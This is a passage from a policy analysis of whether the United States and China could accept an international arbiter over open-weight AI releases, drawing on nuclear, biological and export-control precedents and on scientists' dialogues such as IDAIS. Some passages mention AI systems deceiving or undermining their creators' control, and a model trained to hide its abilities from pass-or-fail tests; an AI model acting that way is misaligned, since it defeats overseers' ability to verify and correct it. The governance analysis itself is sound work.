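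A Council of all the members makes the decisions. It needs two thirds of them present and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and as few as 18 votes could be enough, so the other members could in principle outvote China in its own organisation. China accepted this rule for a body with no power over Chinese models, which is weak evidence about whether it would accept the same rule for a veto.

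WAICO would need a different design to judge releases. With the Council's approval, it may take money from companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. This funding is acceptable for a training programme but would be a conflict of interest for a body ruling on those companies' models. A member can also leave with a year's notice, and several generations of models come out in a year.

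The United States is not a member of WAICO and has little reason to join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralistic or will spread Chinese-led standards. Caixin Global (2026) links WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards, and American officials would probably do the same.

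### Proposals for stronger bodies

Private groups and advisers have proposed bodies with more power. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect the most capable AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. It would not regulate models that companies and open-source projects developed below a high capability threshold, so it would cover open-weight models only above that threshold.

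In 2024 a UN advisory body took a more cautious view, recommending the scientific panel and the Dialogue. It thought states might need an institution with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training. The agreement would prevent anyone from training the most powerful models, so the question of whether to release them would not arise.

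Neither government has adopted any of these proposals, which would burden the two countries unequally. Inspectors with authority over all frontier models would mostly inspect American companies, while an arbiter for open weights alone would mostly judge Chinese ones.

### What the two governments say

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, who headed the White House's science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials who don't believe in a danger have no reason to give anything up for protection against it. But the administration has since acted on hacking risks at home, so disbelief no longer explains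 its position very well.

A month later American diplomats repeated the policy in a UN disarmament committee. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and wrote that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. They also called compliance with arms control agreements essential and asked other countries to hold violators accountable. So the administration accepts binding international rules for weapons, at least in principle, but objects to them for AI.

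President Trump took the same line at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. He said that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but reports of his next sentence differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". AFP's report, in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), has "globalist regulation". Either wording would cover an arbiter with a veto, but the second is aimed at international rules, while the first would rule out strict American ones too.

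At talks in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Since 2025, China's policy has been that AI governance should run mainly through the UN and respect national sovereignty. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for rules based on international consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", meaning American export controls. CSIS thinks Beijing hopes to use the UN to blunt American leadership and win influence. China weakened Ma's complaint a year later by proposing its own export controls on AI.

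China therefore sounds much more willing than the United States to accept international governance, but it has been supporting bodies that place no obligations on it. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries with less AI) a "core issue". The request is reasonable, but it would also direct the panel's attention towards Chinese aid and away from Chinese models. Consensus rules give Beijing a similar advantage, because a state can block any decision that needs its consent.

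### Are they more willing to share control of closed models?

If the US and China refused an arbiter mainly because they want to promote open weights, they should be more willing to share authority over closed models, because they can restrict closed models without losing any of the influence they hope to gain from open ones.

The American record gives no sign of this. Kratsios and the diplomats rejected international control of AI in general, and the October statement doesn't mention open weights. In June 2026 the government took control of a closed model, Fable 5, but acted alone, through the Commerce Department. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump said in September that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews, and that he praised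 the companies' "self-policing". Many of the companies' best models are closed, but the accord was between American companies and their president.

The bodies that Washington opposes are also friendly to open source. Guterres said the Dialogue should encourage open-source tools, among other things. At the Dialogue's first meeting, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, recommended open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to meet local needs, Xinhua reported. If the administration's main concern were protecting open models, it could have joined and found plenty of support.

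Washington tolerates some foreign testing, such as Britain's testing of Fable 5, a closed model, and of Kimi K3 before its release. In both cases the tester was an ally and could not block anything, which suggests that who the outside body is and what powers it has matter more than whether the model is open or closed.

The history also suggests that open-weight policy isn't the reason Washington refuses. CSIS recounts that during Trump's first term the United States endorsed international AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Biden it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and supported a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024. Washington's attitude to international bodies changed sharply in 2025, but American developers could publish weights both before and after. None of those agreements gave anyone a veto, though, so they don't show that a different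 president would accept one.

Chinese policy supports both open source and international bodies. Li Qiang promoted both in his speech proposing WAICO, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). There is less evidence about Chinese closed models. Beijing has not offered to let foreigners decide whether Alibaba may deploy Qwen4-Max, but it is unclear whether anyone has asked it to.

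Because the best American models are closed, an arbiter for open weights alone should appeal to Washington commercially. Yet its official statements reject international control without making an exception for such an arbiter, so the refusal must have a reason other than the cost to American developers.

Open-weight policy may still be a secondary obstacle. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch in September listed "different business models" among the things dividing the two countries on AI. A veto on open releases would hurt China more than the United States for now, which would give Beijing reason to bargain hard if it ever took such a proposal seriously. But it is difficult to measure a government's other motives when it refuses all outside authority.

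### Other reasons to refuse

Both governments cite sovereignty, and both have resisted arbiters whose authority they had previously accepted. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels. The United States walked out of the case and rejected the judgment. China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but when a tribunal under that convention ruled on the South China Sea in 2016, China dismissed the ruling as null and void.

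Concerns about sovereignty don't always stop a government from accepting an arbiter, though. Both countries joined the World Trade Organization because they expected to gain more from trade than they would lose in disputes, and its panels have ruled against each of them. The United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to function since December 2019. A government may therefore accept an arbiter while it benefits from the arrangement, then disable it once it stops benefiting.

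Each power also fears that its rival would control the arbiter. In its 2025 Action Plan, the White House complained of Chinese influence in international AI bodies and promised to counter it, and an organisation based in Shanghai with Russia and Iran among its members will not reassure it. China has warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Voting rules could not easily satisfy both. If each power had a veto, as in the UN Security Council, the arbiter could never rule against either. Without vetoes, each could lose to a majority assembled by the other. A panel of technical experts might seem more neutral, but governments would still argue over who appointed them. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN's scientific panel because the panel had a Russian member.

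Military secrecy is another reason to refuse an arbiter, and it applies to both open and closed models. The UN Dialogue and WAICO can exclude military AI because they only discuss policy or offer help. An arbiter testing for dangerous capabilities could not separate military from civilian AI as easily, since the same model can find flaws in a hospital's network or an enemy's. If the US government gave its classified hacking tests to a joint body, China could learn which attacks American agencies consider most serious, and a developer could train its model to fail the tests. Without them, however, the arbiter might miss dangerous capabilities.

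The American lead also gives Washington a reason to refuse an arbiter. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," Trump said in September. A country that believes it is winning will see delay as a disadvantage, even if the arbiter is fair and approves nearly everything. This objection is strongest for closed models, which make up most of the American lead, so on this point Washington has more to lose from sharing control of them than of open models.

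The United States seems to refuse an arbiter mainly because it fears losing its lead and fears Chinese influence. Those fears also explain why its policy changed in 2025, whereas appeals to sovereignty are much older. The evidence on China is less direct. Beijing has strong reasons to keep control over its companies and military secrets, but it has not had to turn down a serious proposal, partly because Washington rejects international governance first.

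### Could each government keep its promise?

Even if both governments agreed to obey an arbiter, each would need to be able to stop its own developers and to tell whether the other had stopped theirs.

#### The United States

An American developer told to withhold its weights could sue under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

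Courts faced a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to put encryption software online because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption source code, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system violated the First Amendment, because officials had unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Two other appeals courts soon held that the First Amendment covers computer code, though one allowed the government to restrict what code does.

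Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers read to learn how something works. Nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers for their meaning. A developer could answer that the weights contain its choices about what the model will tell people. A court that accepted this argument might still allow a narrow restriction based on what a model can do, such as design a pathogen.

A treaty would not remove the problem. In 1957 a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. If weights are speech, a final ruling from an arbiter abroad would be especially vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, since the developer could not appeal to an American judge. The government could instead run its own licensing system, with short deadlines and quick access to a court, and use the arbiter's findings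 as evidence. An American judge could then overrule the arbiter, so its veto would be closer to advice.

American politics could also block or undo the promise. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. In 1999 a treaty banning nuclear tests got only 48 votes. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it. Even with a treaty, Congress might have to pass a law to give the arbiter's decisions force in American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although the United States had agreed by treaty to comply with that court's decisions.

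#### China

The Chinese government has fewer legal obstacles, since a developer is unlikely to defeat it in court. Its legislature also approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing. But the government could abandon a promise just as easily, because China has no independent court to enforce an agreement against it and foreigners learn little about what officials tell companies.

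How much this matters depends on what China has promised. If Beijing agreed to apply a common danger threshold itself, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested a model honestly until the weights were public and the harm was possible. Compliance with an arbiter's veto would be easier to check, because anyone could see a forbidden model on a public repository. The arbiter could also compare digital fingerprints of the published files and the model it had tested to confirm that the developer had not swapped them.

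If an anonymous user posted a forbidden Chinese model, foreigners would find it hard to identify who was responsible. Beijing could say the model was stolen, and the arbiter would need access to the developer's computers and staff to check. The same would apply to an American model, except that the company's employees or a congressional committee might reveal what had happened.

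## What do earlier agreements between rivals to restrict technology show?

Governments have tried to stop dangerous technologies from spreading in four ways that resemble something the United States and China might try with open weights: international ownership, a shared monopoly, a ban without inspections and a club of exporters. Rivals have been more willing to restrict other countries together than to submit to an arbiter, though there are partial exceptions.

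### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials were prepared to give them up. A government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants for a plan. They concluded that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium mines and bomb material and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still have power plants, under licence and inspection. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with most of them if the scheme collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

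The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version at the UN in June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that punishment might include atomic attack. Soviet resources would be surveyed first, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could pull out after the survey and lose little. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. It required countries to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, at a time when only the United States had any, and it kept the Security Council veto.

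In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended it. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch and the Soviets argued mostly about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. They think Baruch's plan would have failed anyway for several other reasons. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

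The order of steps is the more useful lesson for AI. If an arbiter began by listing each country's unreleased models, the government that revealed its models first would face the same risk that Baruch's proposed survey posed to the Soviet Union. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most researchers treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some have revived the idea of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also find the plan somewhat encouraging, because a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

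### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, which all five had tested before 1967. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, explains that the other members got in return a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament.

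Some scholars see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain among all its members, and others see it as a cartel run by the superpowers. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two views. It argues that most countries would rather go without a bomb than live in a world where all their neighbours have one, so they comply if they expect others to. A few want a bomb regardless. The superpowers can coerce those countries because there are only a few, which lets the rest feel safe. But the superpowers have to collude, since either could take advantage of the other's restraint.

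The superpowers had not always worked together like this. Coe and Vaynman think they changed course because France and China became more difficult allies once they had nuclear weapons. In a set of reviews, *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues instead that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington cared more about preventing war once Soviet missiles could hit American cities. Coe and Vaynman's explanation implies that a government turns against the spread of a technology when its allies become harder to manage. Nuti's implies that it does so when it becomes vulnerable itself, which is closer to the fear of cyberattacks that Washington and Beijing now share.

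A ban on nuclear weapons does little if countries can buy the means to make them. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including both superpowers, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that without a suppliers' cartel like this one, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder, which spreads the technology.

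More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of these weapons, while earlier studies found less effect. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea joined and later left, and the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes have not disarmed. Ariel Petrovics wrote for the Quincy Institute in January 2026 that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported.

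The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has something like an arbiter, but mainly for countries without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects those countries and can report violations to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have vetoes. The agency cannot decide whether the United States or China may keep its warheads.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

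President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself.

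The Soviet Union signed too, then expanded its weapons programme, partly inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but could expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. It did so even though it had complained most about the Soviet violation, which had shown the need for inspections.

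For AI, the Biological Weapons Convention is a better guide to a promise not to build a capability than to a promise not to publish one. A developer can train a dangerous model in secret, as the Soviet program Biopreparat grew germs, but releasing it to the whole world is necessarily public.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of countries that export arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Members agree on lists of sensitive items and tell one another about some of their sales. Under the founding document, however, the decision to allow or refuse a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Its Cold War predecessor, the Western group CoCom, was stricter because any member could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

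The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. Members add items to the control lists by consensus, so any member can block an addition. According to the Swedish arms research institute SIPRI, Russia vetoed several additions, and a growing number of countries adopted controls on their own. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU added some advanced computing chips to its control list in September 2026, partly to match commitments its member states had made within Wassenaar.

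The Wassenaar list would not cover published weights even if members enforced it perfectly. The general notes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning anything available without restrictions on passing it on. Weights published under the MIT licence would qualify. Members repeat the exemption in their own rules, as Global Affairs Canada did in its 2024 guide, and American law has its own exemption for published material.

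The exemption makes less sense for published weights, which are already a working product, than for a physics paper, which a foreign engineer still has to turn into a machine. But changing the rule would require every member's consent, including Russia's, and the new rule would not bind China.

### Denying others is easier than obeying an arbiter

| Arrangement | Whom it restricts | Who checks | Who can act on a violation | Result |
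|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Every country, including both powers | The international owner | The UN, without vetoes | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mainly countries without bombs | The IAEA | The Security Council, with vetoes | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Buyers | Each exporting government | Each exporting government | Common conditions, weaker when exporters disagree |
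| Biological Weapons Convention | Every member | Nobody | The Security Council, with vetoes | Large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Buyers | Each exporting government | Each exporting government | Shared lists, blocked at times by one member |

Only the Baruch Plan would have put the strongest powers under an authority they could not block, and they never adopted it. The agreements that mainly restricted other countries survived, presumably because they required the strongest powers to give up less. For example, the superpowers could sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty without surrendering any warheads.

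Four cases prove little, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a serious counterexample. The United States, Russia and China all accept inspectors from an international organisation at their chemical plants. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so Washington was accepting inspections of weapons it no longer wanted. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

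The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own missiles during the Cold War, but they checked each other's compliance and gave no outsider the final say. So rivals will sometimes accept limits, and even inspectors, but they have not let an outside body decide whether they may keep a weapon they still value.

### What this suggests for open weights

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from transferring bombs to "any recipient whatsoever". Publishing a model's weights transfers the model to everyone, including the publisher's enemies. Washington and Beijing could make a similar promise not to let developers publish models above some level of danger, though each could still build and use such models. They would not need an arbiter for this, but each would have to believe the other's promise, as in the release game.

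Some conditions for such a cartel already exist. Most of the strongest open models come from American or Chinese companies, so the two governments could cut off most of the supply, but not all of it. Mistral, for example, is based in France, whose nuclear weapons program Washington objected to in the 1960s.

The incentives to restrict open-weight AI are weaker than those to restrict nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers stopped tolerating new nuclear powers because a bomb made an ally harder to control. If Indonesia's government builds on Qwen, it also becomes more independent, but Alibaba gains a potential customer and China gains some goodwill. By restricting releases, China would give up these benefits, which the nuclear powers mostly did not get from spreading bombs. Other countries would also want something in return for accepting restrictions, as they did for the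 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Building ten nuclear bombs takes about ten times as much plutonium or enriched uranium as building one, but someone who has one copy of an AI model can make ten more for almost nothing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials found unevenly around the world, which gives inspectors something to count. Other countries can also detect a nuclear test, but model weights leave no physical trace, so a government could hand an ally a copy on a hard drive without anyone knowing.

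AI's civilian value is another obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s, whereas AI is already a major commercial technology. A limit on publishing models would therefore do some harm to businesses and hospitals from the first day. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses of a technology are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Models that find software flaws fit this description well.

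In 1946 a few governments controlled nearly everything to do with the atomic bomb, whereas companies now build most of the leading AI models, and they lobby, sue and compete for customers. Governments then also had Hiroshima as an example of what they were trying to prevent, and no open-weight model has caused comparable harm.

### Are chips the new uranium?

One reply is that inspectors could track computing hardware instead of weights. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An international body could count chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres already counts computing power, though for the US government's own purposes.

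This is the best answer to the objection about traces, and it could work for an agreement on which models to train, but it helps much less with releases. Every bomb uses up fissile material, but a developer needs the training chips only once and can then publish the model for everybody. Inspectors might know about every chip in a data centre and still not know whether its owner will publish the weights next week.

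Limits on chips could stop a criminal from running thousands of downloaded copies of Kimi K3. They would do less to stop an attacker who needs only one copy and can rent a server for a few hours, or who uses a smaller model. The same chips also serve ordinary customers, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

Any such system would also start from an American advantage, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips. Beijing could easily see a chip inventory as a repeat of Baruch's survey, with China revealing what it has while the United States keeps its lead.

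### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why arms control fails. A country could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn other things, some of which could help an enemy.

In one model of arms agreements, one country might arm in secret and another monitors it. For a deal to hold, the chance of detecting an attempt must be high enough that the monitored country does better by complying than by cheating. This minimum rises if cheating could succeed quickly or would bring a large gain in power. The chance of detection also has a maximum, because raising it requires more access, which reveals more of the monitored country's weaknesses. At some point the monitoring country would do better by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. If the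 minimum is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.8, a deal can hold at any chance of detection in between. If the maximum is 0.4 instead, no deal is possible, even though both countries would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

A country can sometimes reach the minimum without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit air forces because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers, and the inspections needed to tell the difference would have revealed too much. British officials, for example, feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons Britain had.

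By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see sites including Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how rivals can check compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them either. Negotiators settled on much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Scientists from both sides had discussed how to check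 arms agreements at the Pugwash conferences since 1957.

Better technical design alone may not have been enough. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union dropped its resistance to inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev became leader.

Any breach of a ban on publishing dangerous weights would be public, as with the battleship treaties. But a navy needed years to finish a battleship, which gave its rivals time to respond, while a developer can upload a model in hours. The two governments would therefore want to check models before release. Those checks would create a severe trade-off between verification and security, because a tester with full access could steal the weights or learn what the other side's military can do with them.

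In a narrower check modelled on the missile sensor, a tester could run an agreed set of tests on the developer's machines and take away only a pass-or-fail result. The developer would keep its weights and most of its secrets, but having only that result would make it harder to detect a model trained to hide its abilities.

Coe and Vaynman think a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a country was complying. That is a strong argument for an arbiter, but both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep out spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

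## What have talks between American and Chinese scientists achieved?

An agreement needs a check that reveals only whether a country is complying, and scientists can start designing one before their governments are ready to negotiate. Diplomats call talks between experts who don't speak for their governments track-two dialogue. The experts first try to agree on the facts and on what their words mean. They then take the results to officials at home, who have a draft to start from if politics later allows a negotiation. The talks carry little political risk, because an expert can suggest an idea that would look like a concession if a diplomat proposed it, but they aren't binding, and a government can ignore any idea it dislikes.

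Organisers often hope to bring officials in later, which would make the talks track 1.5. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, describes one such plan with Chinese and Asia-Pacific partners. Their talks are about "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country looks for ways its nuclear weapons might be used by mistake or without authorisation. The plan included inviting American experts to an arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry.

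### The Pugwash precedent

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first of a series of conferences that still continues. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* treats the conferences as a precedent for today's meetings on AI.

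At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground, where cheating was hardest to detect. The scientists had helped with the technical problem but couldn't settle how many inspections each government would accept.

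The conferences may have had more influence on missile defence. In 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued at Pugwash that missile defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders still favoured such defences in 1967, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like these gave Soviet scientists arguments to use with their own leaders. Sceptics point out that Moscow chose its delegates, that Western officials long suspected Pugwash of serving Soviet propaganda, and that the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, such as the cost of missile defence. Even if Evangelista is right, the treaty came eight years after the scientists made their argument, and developers publish stronger open models every few months.

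### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) gives the meeting's statement in English and Chinese, with 19 signatories. The signatories wanted governments to define red lines and be able to shut down any system that crossed one. In the English version, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their most advanced models will not cross the lines. In the Chinese version, they must prove this to obtain regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence.

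The group named its red lines in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
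- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The signatories also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules passed an international audit. The auditors would be a kind of arbiter of countries' regulations rather than of individual models. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Those in Beijing included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, which is now Z.ai.

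In Venice that September, the scientists worked on how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince scientists that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

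The Venice statement also contains the group's most detailed ideas about verification. States might check one another's claims through independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted methods that protect private information and could also check declarations of large training runs. They said these methods still needed research, and asked governments and philanthropists to fund it. Signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

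The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about AI systems that deceive people. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two of them worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

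In April 2026 the group met in London and focused on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It warned that people with minimal technical capacity would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, which fits the direction of this forecast, though those attacks used known weaknesses.

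#### What the statements propose about open weights

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement, which has the clearest proposals on publishing weights. The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They consider delay particularly important for open-weight models because a release can't be undone. They also want developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, which they expect to slow its spread but not to be enough by itself.

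A delay would help more against hacking than in biology, where better defences may take years to build. The statement doesn't specify a threshold or a length for the delay. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, but it asks each country to develop its own testing and doesn't repeat the earlier calls for an international body.

The earlier statements are less direct. At Ditchley the scientists recommended registering powerful models, "including open-source copies and derivatives". A regulator could register GLM-5.2, but would struggle to find every modified version on private computers. The scientists also wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. Taken literally, this rules out publishing the weights of any model that might cross a red line, but the signatories didn't draw that conclusion.

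The Beijing statement calls for "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models, which could include a ban on publishing them. Neither the Venice statement nor IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement mentions weights. Some of the Venice statement's safeguards, such as shutting down a model when someone uses it outside its intended setting, assume that a developer still controls the model.

### Other channels

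The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held talks on military AI since 2019, and the results include a shared glossary of AI terms. At the World AI Conference in 2025, Brian Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

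Other experts have tried to win wider support for red lines. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asking governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, according to *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

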